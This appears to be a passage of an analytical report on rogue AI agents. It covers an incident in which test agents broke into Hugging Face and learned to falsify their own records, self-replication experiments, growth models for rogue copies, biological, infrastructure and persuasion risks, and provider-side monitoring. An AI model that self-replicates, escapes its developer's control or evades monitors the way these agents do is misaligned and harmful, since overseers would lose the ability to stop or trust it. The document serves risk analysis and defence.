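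Agents that share information would not respond to decoys independently, because they could warn one another. On the message board, some agents warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flags, believing that seeing one would disqualify them. They could have shared warnings about decoys in the same way, although the first agent to touch one would already have alerted the defenders. OpenAI is adding decoys to its research systems. Decoys would suit those systems well, because a legitimate hacking test never requires an agent to use a fake administrator password on the company's own network.

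In *Friendly Fire*, the AI Now Institute found that defensive AI agents can be turned against their users. An agent that investigates a break-in has to read files the intruder wrote, and those files may contain instructions aimed at it. An investigating agent should therefore have only the permissions its job requires. Hugging Face's agents, for example, needed to read logs, which an agent can do without the passwords to the servers it is studying.

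### Noisy or lucky

The evidence on how well defenders did is mixed. It is encouraging that the agents were extremely noisy, crashing a server, scanning networks and setting off alarms at two companies. Hugging Face discovered its break-in with the help of AI, and the incident lasted under three days and did limited damage. But OpenAI had already seen the agents misbehave three times, and it learned of its own role only from a routine request to cancel some passwords. Most of the attacking agents also disappeared for unknown reasons before anyone shut them out.

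Luck played a large part at OpenAI and a smaller one at Hugging Face, whose alarms worked as designed but too slowly. The record suggests that defenders noticed the intruding agents fairly easily but found it hard to decide to stop them. This is better for defenders than the reverse, because a company can change its rules about when to stop a test much faster than it can invent a new way to detect intruders.

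The defenders' success is weak evidence that they could stop an agent hiding on machines nobody is watching. These agents were only trying to pass a test, so they had little reason to hide or spread. When Hugging Face locked them out, one of the remaining agents assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. An agent trying to survive would probably have moved elsewhere. The agents also ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could end the whole attack by stopping its own test.

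The attackers had other unusual advantages. OpenAI had switched off safeguards, supplied a very persistent model and paid for tens of thousands of agents to run at once. It reports that the instructions and software in its normal products can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. A criminal could run an open-weight model without these restraints, but would have to pay for the computers, and the model would probably be weaker.

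In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. It would be the last if the next dangerous agents went unnoticed until they had done serious harm. The July attack doesn't rule that out, because its agents never seriously tried to hide from people. But they did spend days learning to falsify their own records, and they lacked only a reason to use that skill against the defenders.

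## Whether a rogue agent can survive and multiply outside its developer's control

OpenAI was able to end the July attack because the agents were running on its own computers. To survive a shutdown by its developer, an agent would have to run somewhere else. It would need a capable model, computing power, a way to earn money or steal resources, a way to copy itself and a way to avoid removal. It could survive for a while without copying itself, but defenders would then have only one copy to find and remove.

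No known agent has met all five requirements. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) notes that AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of their own confinement. He still calls full escape hypothetical, though perhaps near.

### Carrying a model or renting one

Some agents would have a copy of their own weights and could run on any machine powerful enough, without anyone's permission. Others consist only of instructions and memories, and send every request to a model that a company runs for paying customers.

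*Personality Self-Replicators* is an essay about agents that rent their model. Its example is OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into a long-running agent. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, and an agent can upload that text to a new server in about a second. The weights of a large model may be a million times bigger.

| Requirement | Agent that carries its own weights | Agent that rents model access |
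|---|---|---|
| Capable model | Met for open-weight models; a closed model would have to steal its own weights | Met until the provider cuts the agent off |
| Computing power | Needs a powerful graphics chip | Needs only a cheap or free server |
| Income | Unproven | Unproven, and it must also pay for the model |
| Copying | Met in laboratories, against easy targets | Easy |
| Avoiding removal | Largely untested | Largely untested, and several companies could each stop it |

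### What the replication experiments found

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from RepliBench, a set of tests of the separate skills an agent would need to survive and multiply. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

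These were simplified tasks in controlled settings, often with simulated banks and cloud companies. UK AISI treats failure on them as evidence that a model can't replicate, but doesn't treat success on all of them as proof that it can. One reason is that the skills have to work in sequence. An agent with an independent 60 per cent chance at each of four stages would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers, so good scores at obtaining computing power may be a poor guide to how models would do with real providers.

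In May 2026 the security laboratory Palisade Research tested hacking and copying together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put an agent on one machine and a website with a single planted flaw on another. The agent had to find the flaw, take control of the second machine, copy a model onto it and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task.

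| Model that did the hacking | Model it copied | Runs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 81% |
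| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 33% |

The 81 per cent result, which attracted the most attention, is for Opus 4.6 installing Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen instead of copying themselves. The 33 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B is more important because that model did copy itself. It runs on a single data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and it is small enough for a high-end consumer graphics card.

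Leaving out refusals raises the success rate of some models a lot. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, and if those count as failures, its success rate falls from 19 to 7 per cent. For an agent that someone releases on purpose, the higher figure is the better guide, because that person can reword the request or retrain the model until it complies.

The copies could also spread further. Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy launching the next attack. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

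In the larger set of tests, later steps succeeded less often. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded 19 per cent of the time on the first target, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. With one try at each, it would get through all three about once in a thousand attempts. A real agent could keep trying, though each failed break-in would be another chance to set off an alarm. Ten independent tries at 19 per cent give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success.

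The targets had no firewall or intrusion detection, and they stored login details where real websites rarely expose them. The agent also knew which machine to attack, and that machine had a suitable chip. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are both hackable and powerful enough. Palisade's public simulator leaves out this bottleneck. In The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the simulated Opus makes 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes, but only because the supply of targets never runs out. Palisade calls this an upper limit.

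According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 467*, researchers from Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere have built another prototype, which runs on the graphics chips of the computers it takes over. Anthropic has studied whether replication could work on much weaker devices. On 12 October 2026 it announced that models with under 30 billion parameters could perform the individual steps of replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* adds that GLM-5.2 and stronger models did complete it, in tests that left out some security steps.

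Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a partisan account that quotes Anthropic's post, reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight test machines in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 was far too large to run on a household device, so it did the hacking from a separate server and installed a small model on each target. Opus also spread a different model rather than itself.

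Anthropic also linked 15 cheap television boxes and ran a small Google model across them at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second. At that speed, writing a million tokens takes about a month. Many of the agents in the July attack had transcripts millions of tokens long, so an agent working the same way on these boxes might need months for a single break-in.

Anthropic expects small models to be able to replicate by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate* quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who detected a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said nobody yet knows how likely such spread is. The forecast seems plausible for a simplified test network, but that is weak evidence of how well such slow agents would do against real defences.

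In all these experiments, the researchers told the agents to spread, so the results measure only the agents' ability to do so. According to Air and colleagues, AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. This is somewhat reassuring about agents that might go rogue by themselves, but it doesn't reduce the risk that someone will deliberately tell an agent to spread.

### How fast defenders would have to remove copies

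A rogue population grows if copies multiply faster than defenders remove them. Suppose each copy rents a machine for $2 an hour, the top of the price range for the chip that runs Qwen3.6-27B, and earns $3 an hour, an invented figure. It saves $24 a day. If every copy keeps a month's rent paid in advance, starting another costs about $1,460. A copy takes 61 days to save that much, so the population doubles every 61 days if defenders remove none.

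Now suppose defenders remove a share m of the copies each day. The population shrinks if fewer than half of the copies survive long enough to pay for another:

(1 − m)^61 < 1/2.

If 1,000 copies of a rogue agent would grow to 64,000 in a year with no removals, defenders would have to remove more than about 1.1 per cent of the copies a day to shrink the population. Removing 0.5 per cent a day would leave about 10,000 copies after a year, and removing 2 per cent a day would leave about 40.

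With other prices, the time a copy needs is

T = P ÷ (r/c − 1) days,

where P is the number of days' rent it pays in advance, r is what it earns an hour and c is its hourly rent.

| Earnings an hour | Rent an hour | Rent paid in advance | Days to fund a second copy | Daily removals that stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $2 | 1 month | 61 | 1.1% |
| $6 | $2 | 1 month | 15 | 4.5% |
| $3 | $1 | 1 month | 15 | 4.5% |
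| $2.20 | $2 | 1 month | 304 | 0.2% |
| $3 | $2 | 1 week | 14 | 4.8% |
| $3 | $2 | 1 day | 2 | 29% |

Better models could change most of these numbers. They might earn more, and small models that match today's large ones would cut the rent. Doubling earnings has the same effect as halving rent, because only the ratio matters. The advance payment depends more on the hosting company's terms and on how much risk the agent takes. A copy that keeps only a day's rent in reserve can multiply quickly but shuts down after a day without work. Better models would also hide better, but defenders could use them to search, so the removal rate could rise or fall.

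The $3 is the most doubtful figure. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of the four runs. Four days is a short time to build a business, and stronger models have appeared since. But a copy that earns nothing cannot pay for another, and $5,000 would cover its rent of $2 an hour for only 104 days.

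If rogue agents have to rent their machines, defenders only need to remove half of the copies within two months. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intruder, which would be more than fast enough if it applied to rented machines. It may not, because a hosting company has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time and causes no trouble.

An agent on stolen machines needs no savings, so it can multiply as fast as it can break in. Each copy in Palisade's experiments took 30 to 60 minutes. If a population doubled every hour, defenders would have to remove more than half of it every hour, which people could not do by hand. Anthropic expects a population on household devices to take days to double. If doubling took three days, defenders would have to remove about 21 per cent a day. Growth on stolen machines would slow once the easy targets ran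 out, but the population might already be large by then.

### Agents that rent their model

An agent that rents access to a model avoids the worst hardware problem, because it doesn't have to run the model itself. It can use a free hosting service, and it looks to the hosting company like any other web application that sends requests to a language model. It still has to pay for those requests, unless it uses somebody else's account. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists gig work, prediction markets, new cryptocurrency tokens, scams and donations as possible sources of money. Many attempts at self-funding agents have failed so far, and according to the essay, it is hard to tell the successes from hype.

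People may help such agents too. The essay mentions a developer who wants to create and release self-replicating agents, and says Vitalik Buterin tried to explain why this was a bad idea.

To remove such an agent, a hosting company can close its server, a payment company can freeze its money, and security researchers can look for flaws in its software. But the model provider is in the strongest position, because as long as only a few companies sell models good enough for long tasks, blocking the agent's requests leaves it without a capable model. The agent could try to get around a block by hiding its requests among ordinary ones, spreading them across several accounts, or switching to another provider.

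A provider's block is much less useful once an open-weight model is good enough, because the agent could rent that model from many hosting companies or run it on its own machine. It would then have most of the advantages of an agent that carries its own weights, but would still have only a small text file to copy.

Agents made of text may also evolve sooner. An exact copy of a model's weights is no better at surviving than the original, but an OpenClaw agent can change its own instructions, and its copies inherit the changes. Versions that spread well would become more common even if nobody designed them to spread. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) treats such inherited variation as one criterion for whether a language model is alive. A defence that works this month may later fail because the few agents it didn't stop have multiplied. Most changes would probably be harmful or have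 no effect, though, and a shrinking population may disappear before a useful change occurs.

The essay predicts harm on the scale of computer viruses, mainly scams, spam and wasted computing power. But viruses can be very hard to get rid of. In 2021 police from eight countries seized servers and arrested people behind the Emotet malware, and within a year it was spreading again.

### Why large numbers may be unlikely

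Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that rogue agents could reach large populations. Few servers open to the internet have the powerful graphics chips they need, and companies that rent out such chips can check their customers. Regular payments leave records with hosts, banks and employers. The 64,000 copies in the example would have to earn about $1.7 billion a year, and it is hard to see how they could do that unnoticed.

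Competition may be an even bigger problem for rogue copies. A lawful business can run the same downloaded model without having to hide, and may get a discount on hardware. If many businesses do this, the price of the model's work will fall towards the cost of running it. A rogue copy that earned $2.20 an hour would need 304 days to fund another, and at $2 an hour it never could.

The models available to rogue agents are also weaker than the best ones in laboratories. Open-weight models trail closed ones by some months, and a closed model would have to steal its own weights from its developer before it could run elsewhere. Defenders can use the stronger models in the meantime.

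The counterargument is that each of these barriers except competition weakens as downloadable models improve, and nobody can recall a model once it is released. The first 35-billion-parameter Qwen model in Palisade's table never made a working copy, but its successor, of the same size, succeeded 13 per cent of the time. A model that can't cover its own costs today may have a successor that can, running on the same graphics card.

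This reply is right about the agents' ability but weaker about their growth, because lawful competitors and defenders can download the improved models too. Rogue agents gain most where nobody competes with them or looks for them. That suggests they would make money from crime rather than honest work, and run on neglected machines rather than rented ones. Victims of crime complain, which helps defenders find the agents, but the owner of a television box that runs slightly slower than usual may never notice.

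### What would settle it

Researchers could test the income requirement by giving an agent running on an open-weight model a month's rent, letting it look for lawful work under supervision for six months, and publishing what it earned and spent. If such agents regularly failed to cover $2 an hour without human help, a population of rogue agents could not yet support itself through lawful work. Researchers would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models.

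The removal rate is harder to measure, because nobody can count the copies that defenders miss. A security organisation could place harmless agents on rented machines and household devices, with the owners' permission, and see how many the hosting and network companies found within 61 days. If the companies found 90 per cent of the planted agents and few or no real rogue agents, there would probably be few real ones to find. If they found only 10 per cent of the planted agents, a year with few detections would be very weak evidence that rogue agents were rare.

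The clearest evidence against the sceptics would be a rogue population that kept growing for several months while defenders tried to remove it, without a human paying its bills or replacing lost copies. A single agent surviving for a year on a forgotten server would not be enough, because it would show only that nobody had looked there.

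## Attacks beyond software: biology, infrastructure and persuasion

People can repair most of the damage that a rogue agent does from a forgotten server. The agent would need an irreversible success to win permanently. By the single domain theorem, one such success would make every other defence irrelevant, so it matters whether any domain outside software allows one.

The speculative ratings by otto.barten and Martin cover six domains and are not based on measurements. The two wrote for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that studies threats to humanity's survival.

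| Domain | Who has the advantage now | Main open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Attack, strongly | Whether defenders can detect new pathogens as fast as attackers can make them |
| Software | Attack, moderately | How many zero-days attackers find, and how quickly defenders adopt better tools |
| Persuading whole populations | Unclear, perhaps attack | Whether truth prevails |
| Persuading individuals | Unclear, depends on context | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions, and whether defensive AI can counter it |
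| Physical defence | Depends on context | Speed of response, speed of buying equipment, new weapons |
| Economic niches | Uncertain | How much business an agent needs before it can take over |

The last row concerns whether well-behaved AI systems could fill the markets where a rogue agent would earn money. They could hardly fill criminal markets, and otto.barten and Martin suspect an agent might need little money anyway. But money only pays for an attack, so biology, physical infrastructure and persuasion are the domains most likely to decide the outcome.

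### How an outbreak outruns its cure

An attacker has to release a contagious pathogen only once, because infected people pass it on. Defenders have to make a countermeasure for everyone at risk. If N people are infected at the start and the number doubles every d days, then after t days it is

N × 2^(t/d),

until immunity or changes in behaviour slow the spread. The figures below are invented and start from 100 infected people.

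| Doubling time | Days until a vaccine is ready | People infected by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 100 | About 105 million |
| 5 days | 50 | About 100,000 |
| 10 days | 100 | About 100,000 |
| 10 days | 50 | 3,200 |

Doubling the time a disease takes to spread helps as much as halving the time to a vaccine. Slowing the spread is often easier, since masks and air filters work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Early detection also reduces how far the disease spreads before a vaccine arrives. If infections double every five days, detecting the outbreak 20 days sooner means one-sixteenth as many people are infected by then.

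Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 RAND study, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, as finding that attack currently has the advantage and that AI may increase it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also sees an asymmetry in biology, but thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence, according to the essay *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*. The doubling calculation supports the view that attack has the advantage, but only if someone has already made a pathogen that spreads easily and the population has little immunity to it.

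### Whether AI helps people make a pathogen

AI models do very well on written tests of biology. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. OpenAI did so for GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic for Claude Opus 4, and Google DeepMind for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after an early-warning test. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had no definitive evidence that their models could give such help, so their decisions to add safeguards don't establish that the models could.

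The best direct test took place in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned half to use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

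Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent of those without it, and they got further through most of the procedures. Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.62.

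The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its result is still good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025.

The participants' experience suggests why AI helped less than the written tests had indicated. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. The models also often gave wrong genetic sequences for one of the tasks, which an expert might have noticed but a novice was unlikely to. AI could therefore help trained biologists more than beginners, but Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about this.

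The trial's figures are not a reliable guide to late 2026. The models it used are more than a year old, and newer tools made for biologists produce fewer errors. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without arousing suspicion.

A rogue agent has no hands, so it would need a human helper or a laboratory that takes orders from software. AI agents can already operate some laboratory equipment. If automated laboratories become common, the need for hands-on skill, which stopped most of the novices, will protect people less, and the laboratories' checks on their customers will matter more.

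Specialised biological models raise a separate concern. Researchers have used one to design a heavily modified virus, although it infects only bacteria. A survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3 per cent had any safeguards. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a proposal for tiered access, which would restrict the data most open to misuse to legitimate scientists. This would do little about tools and data that people have already downloaded, and it might slow research, but it could stop the most dangerous future datasets from spreading.

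### Defences against an epidemic

The earliest defence is to stop an attacker from obtaining the genetic material. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it, and these companies can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and confirm who the customer is. Bengio and colleagues think ordered DNA is probably the easiest route to a modified pathogen. But if 19 out of 20 companies screen perfectly, an attacker can keep trying until they reach the twentieth, so getting every company to screen would help more than improving the checks at companies that already do. AI may also design harmful sequences that don't resemble anything on the list.

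If a pathogen does get out, defenders have to detect it, and hospitals usually recognise a new disease only after a cluster of patients falls ill. Defenders can also sequence all the genetic material in samples, for instance of sewage, and look for anything that is becoming more common, which works even if the pathogen is unknown. An unsigned research report, *Bioweapons*, credits the Nucleic Acid Observatory with pioneering this kind of monitoring. It could give defenders weeks of extra warning, but only in places where someone is sampling. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, expect AI to improve detection and crisis response but also to enable more sophisticated weapons.

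Far-UVC lamps, which emit ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 222 nanometres, could then slow the spread indoors. *Bioweapons* claims that they inactivate at least 95 per cent of airborne pathogens without harming people. Even if that holds in ordinary buildings, the lamps protect only the rooms that have them, and people also infect one another at close range before the light can work. Vitalik Buterin estimated that better air and other measures could stop even measles, but he assumed that nearly everyone would have them.

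Protective equipment is cruder but easier to stockpile. A well-fitting reusable respirator protects its wearer against almost any airborne pathogen, even if other people take no precautions. Governments can gain a lot without buying one for every citizen, because if the people who run power stations, water works, food deliveries and hospitals can keep working, others can stay at home for weeks without society breaking down.

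Vaccines are the slowest of these defences, although designing one may take only days once scientists have the pathogen's genetic sequence. Testing it, manufacturing it and giving it to people take much longer, and the first authorised Covid vaccines took nearly 11 months. The 100 Days Mission, which the vaccine coalition CEPI leads, aims to cut that time to about three months. As the doubling table shows, even 100 days would be far too slow on its own against a fast-spreading disease.

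Bengio and colleagues call efforts to make society resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested", which fairly describes these defences as a whole. In biology, the case that attack leads defence is strong once a contagious and deadly pathogen has been released, but the case that AI now lets many more people make one is much weaker. Biology is still where a single successful attack is most likely to be decisive, because deaths can't be reversed. The danger would seem more pressing if a larger trial with current models showed that AI clearly increased the number of novices or trained biologists who completed the tasks. Defenders could make it seem less pressing by running a full exercise, from the first suspicious sample to vaccine doses, in under 100 days, or by showing that air cleaning cuts infections in real schools and offices.

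### Power, water and drones

Attacks on infrastructure can do great harm, but people can usually repair what the attackers break. A remote agent can reach the computers that control a power grid or waterworks if they are connected to the internet, directly or through an office network. It can then switch equipment off, change settings and mislead staff about what is happening, but it can't do physical work on site or stop engineers from operating equipment by hand.

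Manual controls helped Ukraine recover from a cyberattack on its electricity supply in December 2015. Hackers took over the control systems of several electricity companies, opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off about 225,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. More than two months later, customers had electricity, but workers were still operating breakers by hand because the hackers had disabled some of the control equipment.

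That remedy depends on having enough workers. Suppose each repair crew can restore one substation every two hours, including the drive. Ten crews could restore 30 substations in six hours, but would need 25 days for 3,000. Larger regions have more crews, so recovery time depends on the number of damaged sites per crew. AI lets an attacker run many more intrusions at once, while the number of people who know how to operate a substation by hand stays the same. That number may even fall as companies automate and older engineers retire.

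Permanent damage would be much worse than an outage. Large transformers are made to order and can take a year or more to replace, so if an attack destroyed many of them, crews couldn't restore power just by switching equipment back on. As the Stuxnet attack showed, though, destroying machinery through its controls is hard. Some protective devices, such as mechanical relief valves that open when the pressure gets too high, also work independently of the control software.

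Water supplies have some similar protection. Full storage tanks can keep taps running for hours after pumps stop, and staff can work many valves by hand, test the water and warn residents not to drink it. None of this replaces electricity for long, because pumps and treatment works need power and their emergency generators need fuel that has to arrive by road. Bengio and colleagues give an example of such dependence from Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when New York's airports reopened fairly quickly but flights remained delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work.

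Attacking with drones may be harder for an agent than disrupting a power grid. The agent could plan routes and steer many drones at once, and it might take over other people's drones. But small drones carry little and their batteries run down quickly, so for each wave of attacks the agent would need human helpers, or robots able to do the same work, to charge the drones, load them and bring them near the target.

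The attacker's price advantage could be very large, however. If a country has 10,000 important sites and protecting each one from drones costs $1 million, the total is $10 billion, while attacking a single site with 100 drones at $1,000 each costs $100,000. otto.barten and Martin list lasers and better surveillance among the possible defences, and ask how quickly anyone could buy and install them. Each site needs its own anti-drone equipment, whereas a software fix can reach a million machines in a day. In this example, attacking a site costs a tenth as much as protecting it, but losing one site out of 10,000 would not bring down a country.

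Operators have well-tested ways to limit the damage from an intrusion. They can divide their networks so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest, and keep backups offline, where an agent can't delete them. Manual operation is the last resort, and staff need to practise it. A utility that ran for a week each year with its control computers switched off would know whether its fallback works. Many utilities probably couldn't do this today without long preparation.

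There is good evidence that attackers can cause short outages, but the evidence that they could cause a collapse from which a country doesn't recover is weak and rests mostly on scenarios in which many systems fail together. That judgement would change if an intrusion destroyed hard-to-replace equipment across a whole region, or if cheap robots let a remote agent do physical work. If several utilities lost all their control computers in a surprise exercise and still kept supplying power, there would be less reason to fear an attack on the grid.

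### How well AI persuades people

An AI agent without a body can try to persuade people to act for it. It might talk an engineer into giving it access, a laboratory worker into running an experiment, or a large part of the public into opposing any attempt to shut it down. The best evidence on how well it could do this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Oxford University, AISI and other institutions ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

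In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. For comparison, other participants chatted about something unrelated. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters also chose the topics and had weeks to prepare.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
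|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Debaters coached with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was estimated to be more persuasive than AI. Its advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it was no more persuasive than the coached ones. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, which favours a dishonest persuader because it can always make up more.

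In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more.

Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after they had discussed a policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision to donate. But an agent that needs someone to open a door today doesn't need the effect to last, and it could keep up the conversation for months. The researchers haven't yet tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

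Changing an opinion about policy or giving away 21 pence is also a long way from committing a serious crime. The participants were paid and talked for about 14 minutes, while most people would ignore a stranger's long messages. A rogue agent could make up for this by contacting many people. If it wrote to 10,000 and one in 1,000 agreed to help, it would have ten helpers. But if one in 100 reported the approach, the authorities would receive 100 reports, which is the attacker's dilemma again.

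Much less is known about how to protect people from AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research found labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and their own participants were very poor at telling when a persuader was making things up. Bengio and colleagues list media literacy lessons and AI-detection software, but say there is little evidence that such measures work against AI. Slowing AI down removed its advantage over the debaters, which suggests that platforms could limit how much an unknown account may send, though nobody could impose that limit on an agent that runs its own website.

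For the most dangerous decisions, it is probably better to assume that an agent will persuade somebody. A laboratory or a power company can require two people to approve any risky step. If an agent could persuade one employee in 1,000, and the two approvals were independent, it would get both only once in a million attempts. The approvals wouldn't be independent if the agent could choose whom to approach or forge one colleague's messages to the other, so the two people should speak in person.

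These experiments are strong evidence that AI is more persuasive than humans in text. They provide much less evidence about whether attack is ahead of defence, because well-behaved AI can be just as persuasive. Earlier studies cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could talk people both into and out of conspiracy theories. A better test would have two AI models argue with the same person, one free to lie and the other required to tell the truth. If the honest model usually won, or if an AI adviser on people's own phones protected them from the lying one, persuasion would look much less like a domain where an attacker needs to succeed only once.

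## Monitoring agents when capable models are widely available

Someone has to notice a rogue agent before anyone can stop it. That might be the company that supplies its model, the operators of the websites it uses, the company that rents it a computer, or defenders watching the wider internet. Each sees different evidence. An agent that runs on a downloaded model can avoid several of them at once, which is the main difficulty for every monitoring proposal.

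### What a model provider can see

When an agent uses a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, the provider usually receives the agent's instructions, its recent actions and their results. The provider can search this material for signs of an attack, look for accounts that behave alike, and ban them.

A spying campaign tested this kind of monitoring in 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September and traced it to a group that it labelled GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The spies told Claude that they worked for a security company, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless separately. They targeted about 30 organisations, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according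 to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

Anthropic took about ten days to map the operation. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations, shared its findings with governments and other companies, and added new classifiers (programs that flag suspicious requests).

Anthropic could see more than any single victim because its records covered all the targets, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded. The harmless-looking pieces got past the model because it assessed each request separately, but the pattern was still visible across whole accounts. Providers therefore need to examine an account's activity over days as well as its individual requests. Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 covers 37 labelled groups, but nobody can calculate a detection rate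 from that without knowing how many groups the company missed.

Bans work less well when the accounts belong to innocent people. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes a trade in stolen model access. Some criminals break into companies' cloud accounts or find their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model. Others run "LLM mixers", which pool the stolen keys and sell access by subscription. One mixer, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), while a comparable legal subscription costs $100 to $250. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

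That supplier was easy to notice because it made at least 17 calls a second, at about $2 each. A rogue agent could be much more careful. If it added $50 a day to the bill of a company that normally spends $10,000 a day on AI, the bill would rise by only half a per cent. Some thieves already test stolen keys with requests too small to set off an alert. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) explains that the provider treats stolen calls as ordinary use, so the invoice may be the victim's first warning. A mixer could also spread one agent's requests over 50 keys, so that each account would show only a fiftieth of them.

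Providers can still read what thieves send through a stolen key, so the theft weakens content scanning less than it weakens checks on customers' names. But providers may see only part of an attack. According to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Google's analysts found that exploit_agent, the automated hacking system on the exposed server, could combine hosted models with models on the attacker's own machines. An attacker could send innocent-looking questions to a provider and do the incriminating work locally.

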